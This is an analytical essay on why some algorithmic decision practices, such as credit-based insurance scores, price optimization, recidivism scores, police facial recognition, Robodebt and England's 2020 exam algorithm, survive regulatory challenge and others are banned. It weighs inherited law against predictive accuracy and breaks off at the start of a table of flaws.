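# Why some algorithmic decision practices survive regulatory challenge and others get banned

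## Four disputed practices and what happened to each

An algorithmic decision practice is the use of a computed score, price or match to decide how to treat a particular person. Insurers set premiums this way, judges consult such scores before sentencing, and police use face-matching software to identify suspects. For years, critics have made much the same complaints about all of these practices, mainly that the tools make mistakes and do the most harm to poor people and racial minorities. Regulators and legislatures have treated the practices very differently. Most American car insurers still price partly by credit history after some thirty years of complaints, while regulators in many of the same states barred a newer pricing method within about two years of starting to examine it. Several US cities and states banned police use of facial recognition, and some of them later allowed it again.

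Most of the evidence on why the outcomes differ comes from four practices: credit-based insurance scores, price optimization in insurance, recidivism scores and facial recognition. A practice has "survived" if it is still lawful and in use, whether or not it is justified.

### What each practice does

A credit-based insurance score is a number that insurers compute from a person's credit record, including late payments and outstanding debts, to predict the cost of that person's insurance claims. Insurers use it to help decide whether to offer a policy and which price tier to place the customer in. The credit-scoring company FICO introduced these scores in the early 1990s and estimates that about 95% of car insurers and 85% of home insurers use them where states allow it, according to *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which American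 state insurance regulators coordinate. Most states allow the practice with conditions, but a few don't allow it for particular lines of insurance, such as car insurance in Massachusetts and home insurance in Maryland.

Price optimization means setting a customer's premium partly by how large an increase the insurer predicts they will accept before leaving. The insurer combines its usual estimate of what the customer will cost with a demand model, fitted to records of who renewed and who accepted a quote. Suppose an insurer expects two drivers to cost $1,000 a year each. If the model predicts that one will leave after a 3% rise and the other will accept 10%, their premiums can diverge even though their risks are the same. Insurers mostly defend a milder version, in which the software adjusts the price factors for whole classes of customer. In a 2013 survey by Earnix, which sells such software,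 45% of large insurers said they used some form of price optimization (NAIC, *Price Optimization White Paper*, 2015). Many states bar the practice without new legislation, because their regulators read existing insurance law as forbidding price differences that do not reflect expected costs.

A recidivism score estimates how likely a defendant or prisoner is to be arrested or convicted again. Age and criminal record are the main inputs, and some tools add questionnaire answers about work, drugs or family. The score is usually a number from one to ten or a label such as "high risk". Judges, parole boards and prison officials use it, normally alongside other information, in decisions about pretrial release, sentences and supervision. American courts have allowed the practice with conditions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consult a score at sentencing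 if it does not determine the sentence and the judge receives a written warning about its limits.

Facial recognition software compares a face image with stored ones, either to confirm who someone is (as at a passport gate) or to find them in a database. It turns each face into a set of numbers and reports a match when two sets are similar enough. The dispute is mostly about police searches of databases. Officers may compare a still from a security camera with custody photographs, or use live cameras to check passers-by against a watchlist, and a match influences whom they stop or investigate. The law varies more than for any of the other three practices. British police use facial recognition under what the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls a patchwork of existing rules, and the government has announced a dedicated law and a watchdog.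 Some American cities ban the technology, and others have no rule about it.

### A finer scale than "survived or banned"

Those outcomes do not sort well into two boxes. Five positions fit them better:

- unrestricted, where no rule constrains the practice in particular;
- allowed with conditions;
- barred by a reading of existing law, where a regulator or court finds that an old rule already forbids it;
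- barred by a new law, which a legislature passes to stop it;
- barred and later readmitted.

| Practice | Most common position | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-based insurance scores | Allowed with conditions, in most US states | Statutes keep credit out of car insurance rates in Massachusetts and Hawaii |
| Price optimization | Barred by a reading of existing law, in many US states | Some states approved filings that used it or gave no public warning |
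| Recidivism scores | Allowed with conditions, in US courts | The EU's AI Act bars crime forecasts about a person that rest solely on profiling |
| Facial recognition by police | No single position | Barred and later readmitted in New Orleans and Virginia; allowed with conditions in Britain |

Most states that allow credit scores with conditions bar insurers from relying on the score alone and require them to tell customers when it counted against them and to file the model with the regulator. Idaho goes further, according to the state-by-state chart in the NAIC's *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025), by limiting the premium under the worst credit factor to twice the premium under the best. Because conditions vary, counts of states that ban credit scores depend on how strict a restriction must be to count as a ban. A January 2024 version of the NAIC's page on credit scores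 listed eight such states, including Nevada and Oregon, but the 2025 chart shows that both allow credit information with restrictions.

It also matters who imposes the ban. Michigan's insurance regulator tried to ban the use of credit scores in setting premiums, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the regulator lacked the authority. Washington's insurance commissioner ordered a three-year halt to the practice in 2022, and that order did not stand either. A Michigan statute now forbids the use of a person's credit score in car insurance rates, though another provision still lets insurers use credit information in premiums if they disclose it. Regulators had more success against price optimization. Bressler's *Price Optimization Has Been Addressed in 18 Jurisdictions to Date* (2015), a law firm's list, runs from a Maryland bulletin of October 2014 to a Connecticut one of December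 2015. Some of these notices prohibit the practice outright. Others, such as Maine's and Indiana's, warn only of a high risk of breaking the law.

In Illinois, price optimization in car and home policies was "unrestricted" in the sense that the state's general rule against unfairly discriminatory rates did not apply to them. In 2015 that rule covered only workers' compensation and medical liability insurance. In August 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed legislation that lets the state review and approve rate changes for car and home insurance (Hancock, 2026, *Pritzker signs bills allowing state to review insurance rate hikes*).

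A practice readmitted after a ban rarely returns on its original terms. New Orleans banned police facial recognition in 2020 and partly lifted the ban in July 2022. Police there now need a judge's approval and may use the software only for 39 violent crimes, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022). Virginia's ban took effect in July 2021 and lasted a year. It applied only to local forces that lacked the legislature's prior approval, and the state police could keep using the technology, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition* (2021).

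### Measuring accuracy

Arguments over these practices often turn on accuracy, and the word covers several different measurements. Suppose a tool sorts 100 released prisoners into 50 high scores and 50 low ones. Over the next two years police arrest 40 of the 100 again. The prisoners belong to two groups of 50:

| | High scores | of whom arrested again | Low scores | of whom arrested again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
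| Group A | 30 | 18 | 20 | 4 |
| Group B | 20 | 12 | 30 | 6 |
| Everyone | 50 | 30 | 50 | 10 |

This score is calibrated, meaning that people with the same score have the same rate of the outcome, whatever their group. In both groups, 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score are arrested.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags. In group A, 28 people were not arrested again, and the tool had given 12 of them (43%) a high score. In group B it was 8 out of 32, or 25%. The rates differ even though a high score implies the same chance of arrest in both groups. The gap comes from the difference in arrest rates, not a programming error. Group A had more arrests overall (22 against 18), so a calibrated tool puts more of its members in the high band, including more who will not be arrested again. When the underlying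 rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no score can be calibrated in this way and also have equal rates of wrong flags and of missed cases across groups.

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the score ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. This example has 40 × 60 = 2,400 possible pairs. The arrested person had the higher score in 1,200 of them, the same score in 1,000, and the lower score in 200. Ties count half, so the AUC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or about 0.71. AUC measures only ranking, so it cannot show the gap between the groups.

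For facial recognition, the numbers of correct and wrong alerts matter as much as the error rates. With a false positive rate of one in a thousand, cameras that scan 10,000 passers-by will produce about ten wrong alerts. If only two of those people are wanted, most alerts will be wrong.

Disparate impact is separate from error. A rule has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but burdens one group more than another, as here, where 60% of group A and 40% of group B get high scores. Frees and Huang (2021), in *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary*, distinguish this from proxy discrimination, in which an insurer relies on a neutral characteristic, such as neighbourhood, that correlates with a protected one, such as race. They add that a legitimate business need can make a practice lawful despite its disparate impact.

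### Four explanations

One explanation is that a practice survives if it passes the legal test that applied to its field before the algorithm arrived, under the defaults and burdens of proof already in place. If so, price optimization should fail in American insurance however well it works, because the law there ties price differences to cost, and it should fare better where that rule is missing.

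The obvious rival explanation is predictive validity, or how well a score forecasts its intended outcome. If regulators and courts keep the tools that forecast well and drop the rest, bans on facial recognition should lift as error rates fall, and recidivism scores, whose AUC is often near or below the 0.71 in the example, should be at risk of a ban. Price optimization fits this explanation poorly, because its critics' main objection was never that insurers predicted customers' behaviour badly.

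Others point to the fairness narrative, the account people give of why someone got a score and whether they deserve the consequence. On this view, people accept scores that seem earned, so scores built on unpaid debts or past convictions should last. A surcharge for staying loyal to one's insurer should not, because it punishes people who did nothing wrong. Frees and Huang list control among the things that make an insurance variable acceptable, since drivers can choose a fast car but not their race.

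The last explanation is that organised interests decide the outcome. Practices survive where a concentrated industry or agency gains a lot and the losers are scattered, and get banned where their defenders are weak or divided. If so, outcomes should follow lobbying effort even where the law and the evidence are the same. Two quick examples point in opposite directions. Clearview AI, which sells face searches over images it gathered largely from social media, hired six lobbyists in Virginia before the state lifted its ban, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*. In Illinois, the two insurers based in Bloomington opposed the 2026 rate-review bills and lost.

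### How far four cases can go

There are as many possible causes as practices, so almost any explanation will fit at least one case. Several causes can also be present at once. In Virginia, crime was rising and Clearview was lobbying in the months before the legislature lifted the ban, and the replacement law required algorithms to have an error rate of at most 2% for every demographic group in federal testing. That reversal fits the fairness, interests and accuracy explanations, and its timing alone can't distinguish between them.

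I think the way these four practices were selected is a bigger problem than their small number. They are well documented because people fought over them, so the sample leaves out scores that nobody noticed or that a company quietly dropped after a bad meeting with a regulator. Those scores may have followed different patterns. Decisions about the same practice also aren't independent. Delaware and Rhode Island both issued price optimization notices that followed an NAIC draft, so the eighteen jurisdictions made fewer than eighteen separate judgments. What companies do can also differ from the law on paper. State regulators told the NAIC that they received few filings that openly identified price optimization, at a time when nearly half of large insurers said they were using it.

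Regulators in Maryland, Georgia, Utah and Colorado rejected an Allstate pricing plan built on a "customer retention" model, while ten other states adopted Allstate plans with such models, according to Consumer Reports (2020). The company and the type of model were the same in each state, so accuracy is unlikely to explain the different outcomes. Differences in state law, regulators and local politics are more likely explanations.

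## The case that inherited law decides

Regulators and courts rarely design a new test for a new algorithm. They judge insurance scores under insurance law, recidivism scores under the rules on sentencing (as in *State v. Loomis*), and government fraud detectors under the law on state intrusion into private life. In its strongest form, this explanation holds that the inherited test settles most outcomes before anyone debates the algorithm itself. The law sets the standard a practice must meet, such as prices that track costs, as well as what happens if no official acts and who loses when evidence is missing.

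The explanation leads to predictions that could easily be wrong. Someone who knows a field's law but nothing about an algorithm's error rates should be able to guess whether the algorithm will survive a regulatory challenge. The same technique should fare differently under different laws even where it works equally well. Officials who want a different result should often fail to get it.

### How American states police insurance prices

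In the United States, insurance regulation belongs mainly to the states. An insurer that wants to change its prices files the new rates with the state insurance department, along with its rules for sorting customers into classes and the supporting claims statistics. Under prior approval, the insurer must wait for the regulator's consent, although some states treat silence as consent after a deadline. Under use-and-file, the insurer starts charging the new rates and files them afterwards. NCOIL (2026), the national council of state legislators who work on insurance, recommends use-and-file for personal lines such as car and home insurance. If an understaffed department never reviews a new pricing model, the insurer can therefore still use it under use-and-file but may be unable to under prior approval.

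The test varies much less. The Wisconsin Legislature's version, which is typical, requires that rates not be "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory". Excessive rates yield unreasonable profits, and inadequate rates are too low to pay future claims. *Disparate Impact and Unfairly Discriminatory Insurance Rates* (Miller, 2009), an actuary's history of the standard, relies on the insurance scholar C. Arthur Williams's definition of "unfairly discriminatory". Under that definition, rates are unfairly discriminatory if premium differences do not correspond to differences in expected losses and expenses, or if differences in expected costs are not reflected in premiums.

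Suppose one class of drivers will cost an insurer $800 each a year in claims, another class will cost $1,200 each, and expenses are $200 per policy. Leaving profit aside, premiums of $1,000 and $1,400 meet the standard, but charging the second class $1,600 does not. Charging everyone $1,200 also fails by Williams's definition, because the first class would then be paying part of the second class's costs.

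The standard came out of price wars. Miller describes how nineteenth-century fire insurers undercut one another until some could not pay claims. In 1866 they formed a national board to set uniform rates, but its members broke their agreements whenever business was good, and the board gave up in 1887. About half the states then outlawed such agreements. Kansas passed the first modern rate law in 1909. New York followed in 1911, after an investigation prompted by the insurer failures and sharp price rises that followed the San Francisco earthquake. Its law let insurers set rates together if they filed them and did not charge different rates for essentially the same hazard. The complaint about discrimination at the time was that rich and powerful customers bargained for prices lower than their risk justified, and it had little to do with race or poverty.

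These laws became nearly universal under the threat of federal antitrust law. In 1944 the Supreme Court held that Congress could regulate insurance as interstate commerce, as the congressional audit agency GAO recounts, and in 1945 Congress returned that regulation to the states through the McCarran-Ferguson Act. The Act suspended federal antitrust law for insurers for three years, after which antitrust law would apply wherever a state had failed to regulate. By 1950 every state had a rating law, mostly copied from model bills that the state commissioners had drafted. Shapo (2020), in *Principles of State Insurance Unfair Discrimination Law*, argues that Congress meant to force cost-based pricing on the states. Shapo, an insurance lawyer and former regulator, gives this account of Congress's intent as an advocate, since he wrote to dissuade regulators from adopting a disparate impact test.

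The court rulings he collects do support the narrower point that judges have taken the cost test seriously. Florida's insurance commissioner tried to stop insurers from using sex, marital status and school grades in car insurance, arguing that none of them causes accidents. In 1983 a state appeals court overruled the commissioner and held that a factor must predict losses but need not cause them.

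This test favours a credit-based insurance score, which passes if it predicts claims, however odd it seems that a late credit card payment should affect the price of car insurance. Critics who say that paying bills has nothing to do with driving are arguing about causation, and in most states they have to take that argument to the legislature. The same test works against price optimization, because a customer's willingness to put up with an increase is not a cost, as Maryland's regulator concluded in a 2014 bulletin.

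Civil rights law has a rival test, under which a defendant has to prove a business necessity for a practice once plaintiffs show that it has a disparate impact. In 2003 a federal appeals court let homeowners bring such a claim under the Fair Housing Act over Allstate's use of credit scores. Allstate settled, and no court decided how to reconcile the two tests. Miller thinks they cannot be reconciled, because removing an accurate factor due to its effect on a minority would leave rates that no longer match costs.

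### What Congress settled in 1970

Inherited law also settled whether insurers could see credit files. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 limited the purposes for which credit bureaus may release a person's file, and Congress included insurance underwriting (deciding whom to cover and on what terms) among them. Insurers had already been buying reports on applicants for decades. When credit-based insurance scores appeared about twenty years later, insurers needed no new permission, and opponents of using credit files in insurance had to persuade legislators to withdraw the existing one.

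The same Act made the practice visible to customers by requiring insurers to tell them when a credit report led to a refusal or a higher price, and to name the bureau that supplied the report. From these "adverse action notices", a driver with no accidents could learn that her credit record had raised her premium, and could then check the file for errors. But in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an insurer owes a notice only if the price is higher than it would have been had the insurer ignored the credit report, so a customer whose middling record only lost her a discount may not be told.

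It is hard to say how much the notices drove the political fight over credit scores. They probably helped opponents by prompting customers to complain, and helped defenders by giving legislators a remedy, disclosure, that stopped short of a ban. Price optimization had no equivalent notice, because no federal rule required an insurer to tell a customer that a demand model predicted he would accept a 10% rise.

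### One practice under three laws

Pricing by sex is a good test because the statistics were much the same wherever the issue arose. Women live longer than men on average, so for a woman, a pension with the same monthly payment costs more to provide and a life insurance policy costs less.

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made female employees pay about 15% more than male employees into its pension fund for the same monthly benefit. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of sex. The Court accepted that women live longer on average, but objected that the department had treated each woman as the average woman, when many would die earlier than their male colleagues.

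Title VII covers employers, and Justice Stevens wrote that the Court did not mean "to revolutionize the insurance and pension industries". Insurers could therefore keep using the same mortality tables for customers who bought policies directly. In 1983, the Court held in *Arizona v. Norris* that employers could not avoid the earlier ruling by offering pensions through outside insurers that paid women less each month. The decision left benefits from earlier contributions on the old terms (Education Week, 1983).

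Outside the workplace, the insurance test applied and the result was the opposite. Shapo cites a 1976 Oregon ruling in which the court contrasted the state's insurance code, which prohibits only unfair discrimination, with its public accommodations law, which prohibits all discrimination. The National Organization for Women spent the 1980s and 1990s trying to extend *Manhart* to insurance and largely failed. In *Gendered Market Devices*, a study of that campaign, the sociologist Krippner notes that no federal statute addressed sex-based insurance prices until the Affordable Care Act barred them in health insurance in 2010. Only a handful of states bar them in car insurance, including California since 2019.

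In the European Union, a 2004 directive forbade sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services but let member states exempt insurance where sex was a determining factor according to "relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data" (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2011, *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*). Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer group, challenged the exemption. Although the exemption already required accurate data, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2011) struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. It had no end date, so states could have set aside equal treatment indefinitely.

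This is about the best evidence for the legal explanation. Sex predicted lifespan equally well in all three settings, and the outcome followed the law that applied. But the comparison isn't a clean experiment, because employers, American insurers and European insurers also differed in political strength, and American insurers lobbied hard against federal bills that would have ended the practice.

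### Sex in the pricing tools

Krippner argues that insurers fought so hard because sex was built into the tools they used to set prices. Lenders faced similar pressure over sex discrimination in the 1970s and gave way with little resistance, although they too had to predict an uncertain event and had plenty of influence in Congress.

Insurers traditionally sorted customers into cells, such as non-smoking women of a certain age, and charged everyone in a cell that cell's average cost. Each cell needed enough people to give a reliable average, and one rule of thumb among actuaries was 10,000. Five yes-or-no factors make 32 cells, which need at least 320,000 customers. Ten factors make 1,024 cells, which need more than ten million. Insurers therefore wanted a few factors that split their customers into large groups, and sex splits them in half. A lender's credit score instead added up points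 for separate items, such as years in a job, so the lender could remove one item without rebuilding the rest.

Insurers also preferred their own claims records to outside statistics, and those records had included sex since the 1950s. To price by a new factor, they first had to collect data on it. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smokers' death rates were 60% higher than non-smokers', but the life insurer Equitable did not price by smoking until the 1980s.

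A Pennsylvania case shows how these habits worked together with the law. In 1986 NOW's state chapter asked the insurance department to make State Farm and other car insurers price by miles driven. Citing a federal transport survey, it argued that women had fewer accidents because they drove less, so sex was only a crude stand-in for mileage. The insurers responded with their own customers' guesses about future mileage, which showed no such gap between men and women. A state court ruled against NOW in 1988 because NOW had not linked mileage to the insurers' actual losses, although the insurers were the ones who could have collected that data.

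Krippner's account qualifies the legal one. A cost-based standard requires price differences to reflect cost, but it does not determine which differences insurers must look for. Sex and mileage could both have met this standard. Insurers chose between them based on the data and methods they already had, and the burden of proof then protected that choice. Some of the apparent effect of law therefore comes from pricing methods that the law left alone.

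But the tools did not withstand an explicit ban. Pennsylvania's car insurers stopped using sex to set rates when a separate ruling required it, and European insurers reworked their prices after *Test-Achats*. Krippner also says she is not trying to explain why most of NOW's lawsuits failed, and she accepts that insurers' money and political influence contributed a lot.

### Who has to prove what

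Missing evidence counted against the challengers in the Pennsylvania case, but against the government in a Dutch case about welfare fraud. Civil liberties groups and a trade union federation sued the Dutch state over SyRI (short for "system risk indication" in Dutch), which combined personal data from tax, benefits and other public bodies to flag people for fraud investigations.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Under Article 8, a state that interferes with private life must show that the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. The court agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The government lost mainly because it would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the judges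 nor the people affected could check how SyRI worked. The court also noted a risk of bias, since officials had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods, but the lack of safeguards was enough to decide the case without a finding that the system was inaccurate. The ruling removed SyRI's legal basis but did not forbid risk scoring in general. The government did not appeal.

Other early disputes were also decided under older law because there was little else to apply. *Adjudication of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making Cases* (Kiesow Cortez and Maslej, 2023) reviews six European and American cases from 2017 to 2022, on subjects from facial recognition to welfare fraud. When the paper was written, the EU's AI Act was still a draft and the US Algorithmic Accountability Act was a bill.

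### New laws that copy old ones

When legislators began to write rules for AI, they mostly kept to inherited law. The Harvard Law Review's *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025) surveys 75 federal and state bills from January 2022 to September 2024, some of them enacted, that bear on AI and discrimination in civil matters. It sorts the bills into four methods of regulation and matches each method to an older legal idea. One bill can use several methods. The percentages below cover only bills that focus on AI bias, leaving out those that mainly set up a commission.

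| Method | What it does | Older legal idea | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Bars AI from certain decisions | Strict liability | Relatively rare |
| Process | Requires notice, appeals or human involvement | Due process | 75% |
| Inputs | Bars data such as race or its proxies | Ban on intentional discrimination | 2 of all 75 bills |
| Outputs | Requires tests or audits for unequal results | Disparate impact | 94% |

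As introduced, an Illinois bill would have stopped AI hiring tools from considering race or using postcodes as a stand-in for it. The version that passed in 2024 regulates the tools' results instead.

The survey supports the legal explanation, except that prohibitions and disclosure rules put demands on AI that human decision-makers do not face. For instance, a New Jersey bill would have let workers demand reasons for an adverse decision that came from an automated tool, although most American employers can dismiss someone without giving any reason. Many of the bills failed, so the survey is evidence of how legislators think, not of which practices survive. It also leaves out criminal justice, including recidivism scores and most police use of facial recognition.

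Copying an old legal test also copies its weaknesses. In a disparate impact case, a model built to predict a business outcome will usually count as a business necessity. There is also a constitutional risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a city had intentionally discriminated when it threw out a promotion exam because of racial gaps in the results. A company that adjusts an algorithm to close such a gap might face the same charge.

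### Does the law decide, or do officials?

The main objection to this view is that officials often reach a conclusion first and then read or rewrite the law to fit it. The phrase "unfairly discriminatory" is loose enough to allow this. Life insurers priced by race from the late nineteenth century until the 1960s, even though New York in 1899, and later other states, forbade them to distinguish between people of the same class and equal life expectancy. The rule kept similar wording long after insurers stopped pricing by race, so something other than the text had changed.

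Regulators could again change the effect of an inherited rule without changing its text. The R Street Institute's *Why 'big data' will force insurance companies to think hard about race*, from a free-market think tank, predicts that regulators who cannot work out how a complex model operates will look at its results. If those fall more heavily on a protected group, it expects regulators to presume unfair discrimination and require the insurer to prove otherwise. A rule about cost would then become a rule about race. NCOIL has gone further by changing the text, with a model law that defines "proxy discrimination" and treats it as unfair discrimination in every kind of insurance. States had already split over Allstate's retention pricing, although their rating laws mostly descend from the same 1946 models.

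Officials who object to a practice quite often fail to ban it because existing law prevents them. Florida's commissioner could not remove sex from car insurance rates in 1983, and Michigan's regulator could not ban credit scores. Maryland's human rights commission argued for about two decades that Equitable's sex-based life insurance premiums were illegal. It lost in 1997, when a court held that state regulation of insurers was not "state action", so the Equal Rights Amendment in Maryland's constitution did not apply.

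Legislatures are much less bound by inherited law. In the 1980s Congress repeatedly rejected bills to end sex-based insurance pricing, and in 2010 it banned the practice in health insurance. The inherited law was the same both times, so it can't explain why Congress changed its mind.

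## The case that predictive accuracy decides

Actuaries usually give a simpler explanation, that credit-based insurance scores have survived because they predict claims well. Few other factors measure the chance of a future claim as well, according to Ken Williams of the Casualty Actuarial Society, the American professional body for people who price car and home insurance. *Regulating Fairness*, the article in the society's magazine *Actuarial Review* that quotes him, also describes research in which credit scores kept their predictive value even alongside telematics, the devices that record how a customer drives. The US Federal Trade Commission had already concluded in 2007 that the scores predict claims.

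On this view, regulation is mostly quality control. A practice survives if it predicts what its makers say it predicts, and if it doesn't, someone eventually exposes it. In 2017 Epic, a large American health records company, released a tool to predict which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The company claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool, but a 2021 study measured its AUC at 0.63. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) recount in *Against Predictive Optimization* that Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version after a run of news reports, so no ban was needed.

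Governments have also given up systems whose outputs proved wrong or impossible to check. The best-known examples are Houston's teacher ratings, Australia's Robodebt and England's 2020 exam grading algorithm.

### Houston's teacher ratings

From 2011 Houston's school district judged teachers partly on a "value-added" score, which compares the growth in their students' test results with the state average for that grade or course. The software company SAS calculated each score and divided it by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. The result put the teacher in one of five bands. If a teacher's students fall 3 points short of the average and the standard error is 1.4, the result is about −2.1 and the teacher is in the bottom band, "well below". If the standard error is 1.6, the result is about −1.9 and the teacher is in the next band up, "below".

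The score made up half of a teacher's appraisal for several years. In 2012 the district made low scores a reason not to renew a contract, and it set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It fell far short of that goal, with between 20% and 25% of them leaving in each of the next few years. The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union with more than 6,100 members, sued. Teachers' unions filed more than a dozen such cases around the country at about that time, according to Education Week (2017).

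In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a case in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the evidence was mostly about secrecy. SAS calculated the teachers' scores, treated its method as a trade secret, and withheld it even from the district, which never audited the scores. The union's expert had far more access than any teacher would and still could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct one, because that meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for every teacher, which might change everyone else's score.

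Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled in May 2017 that the teachers could go to trial on procedural due process, the constitutional right to a fair chance to contest a decision before the state takes away something like a job. He relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The urine samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith thought a teacher with a score that nobody could verify was in much the same position.

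Smith threw out the claim that the scores were too inaccurate to use. The teachers argued that the ratings were volatile, biased against some kinds of classroom and out of line with other measures of good teaching. Smith wrote that even if all that was true, the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". A federal court in Tennessee had already accepted a similar rating at a 68% confidence level.

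The district had dropped its SAS contract in 2016, and in an October 2017 settlement it agreed to stop dismissing teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended value-added dismissals in Houston in practice, because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard. The teachers had sued over the scores' accuracy, but the surviving part of their case concerned their right to check the scores.

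### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an automated system that Australia's government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare benefits it thought it had overpaid. A person's entitlement to those benefits depends on what they earned in each fortnight. The system took income figures from tax records, spread them evenly over the period and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported at the time. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why, and could end up with a debt if they failed to do so.

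A student might earn nothing for half the year while on benefits, then take a job paying $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights. Even if she reports everything correctly, averaging her income over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight she claimed. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the later royal commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

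Deanna Amato found out about her debt when the benefits agency, Centrelink, took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. The agency had sent eight letters to an old address. After she went to court with help from a public legal service, Centrelink finally asked her former employer and her bank what she had earned. Her debt fell from $2,754 to $1.48, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). In November 2019 the government conceded the case before a full hearing.

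Amato's false debt was one of many. The government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), in which the Federal Court of Australia approved a $112 million settlement of a class action. Some people killed themselves after receiving demands for payment.

Here too the legal ground was narrower than inaccuracy. Australian law required a finding about actual fortnightly income, and an average on its own was no evidence of that. The conclusion that Amato owed money was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", in words from the case reported by Information Age (2019). In Houston a rating system passed a rationality test because American courts ask only whether a policy has some debatable relation to a legitimate goal. The two crude methods got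 opposite results under tests with nearly the same name because the law required each government to establish different things.

Robodebt went ahead although officials had been warned about its method, which counts against the idea that bad methods get found out. In late 2014 government lawyers advised that income averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation, and a policy adviser noted that debts calculated this way might be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how tribunals then repeatedly rejected the method while the scheme continued. The judgment approved up to $548.5 million more for the victims, after a royal commission uncovered documents about what officials had known.

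The wider package that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, but according to The New Daily (2026), the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion. The error was simple but lasted more than four years, probably because the people accused had to disprove their debts and the government could dismiss each tribunal loss as an isolated case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies open their algorithms to independent experts, and that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions.

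### England's exam grades

When Covid-19 led the British government to cancel the summer exams of 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to grade students. Schools sent in the grade each student was most likely to have achieved, along with a rank order in each subject. Ofqual expected those grades to be optimistic, and ministers wanted national results to stay broadly in line with earlier years, so Ofqual adjusted the grades with a statistical model, as its *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* explains.

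*The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020), a diagram from the exam board Pearson, shows the model's steps. The model started with the spread of grades that each school's students had earned in the subject from 2017 to 2019. It adjusted that spread if the 2020 students had stronger or weaker earlier results than their predecessors. Then it assigned the grades in rank order. If the adjusted spread for a class of 20 contained two As and one fail, the two top-ranked students got As and the bottom-ranked student failed, whatever the quality of their own work. An outstanding student at a school with poor past results had little chance of a top grade.

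Teachers' grades counted for more in small classes. FFT Education Datalab (2020) found that grades therefore rose more in subjects that typically have few entrants, such as music and modern languages.

On 13 August 2020, Ofqual published calculated grades for A-levels, the school-leaving qualifications that universities use for admission. Nearly 40% were lower than the school's own assessment. Four days later, after protests, it told the exam boards to issue the school's grade wherever that was higher. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* says the calculated grades "did not command public confidence".

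The model's accuracy explains the public anger better than it explains the government's decision to reverse course. Nobody sat the exams, so there were no true grades to compare with the model's, and Ofqual expected the replacement grades to be inflated. The model's main weakness was in grading individuals. Ofqual knew it would misjudge some unusual students and planned to correct their grades on appeal, a step it described as essential when it looked back in December (Ofqual, 2020). The government reversed course before the appeals process could take effect.

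The law played a smaller part here than in Houston or Australia. Students' lawyers had threatened to sue, but no court ruled. Since 2009, one of Ofqual's statutory objectives has been to promote public confidence in qualifications, but that duty probably did not decide the matter, as ministers were facing crowds of teenage protesters.

### Failing by their own standard

In all three cases people could see that the result was wrong about them, or at least had other evidence against it. Amato had payroll records, and the students had their teachers' grades. One of the Houston plaintiffs, Daniel Santos, had won teaching awards and still received an "ineffective" rating. People who receive a forecast rarely have such evidence. A defendant whom a judge detains as "high risk" can't show that he would have stayed out of trouble, and a driver who pays more because of her credit record can't prove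 that she won't crash next year. Errors in forecasts show up only when someone collects the outcomes for thousands of people, and usually only the system's developer or user has the data.

Wang and colleagues, computer scientists at Princeton and Microsoft, base their argument on this imbalance. They call a system "predictive optimization" if it uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. Robodebt falls outside the definition because it applied a fixed rule to past income. Sellers of predictive optimization typically promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues argue that the public accepted these systems because of those promises, so a system that breaks them loses its claim to legitimacy under any theory of justice.

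They then set out seven flaws that they think arise from the method itself, so that better engineering won't remove them.

| Flaw | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
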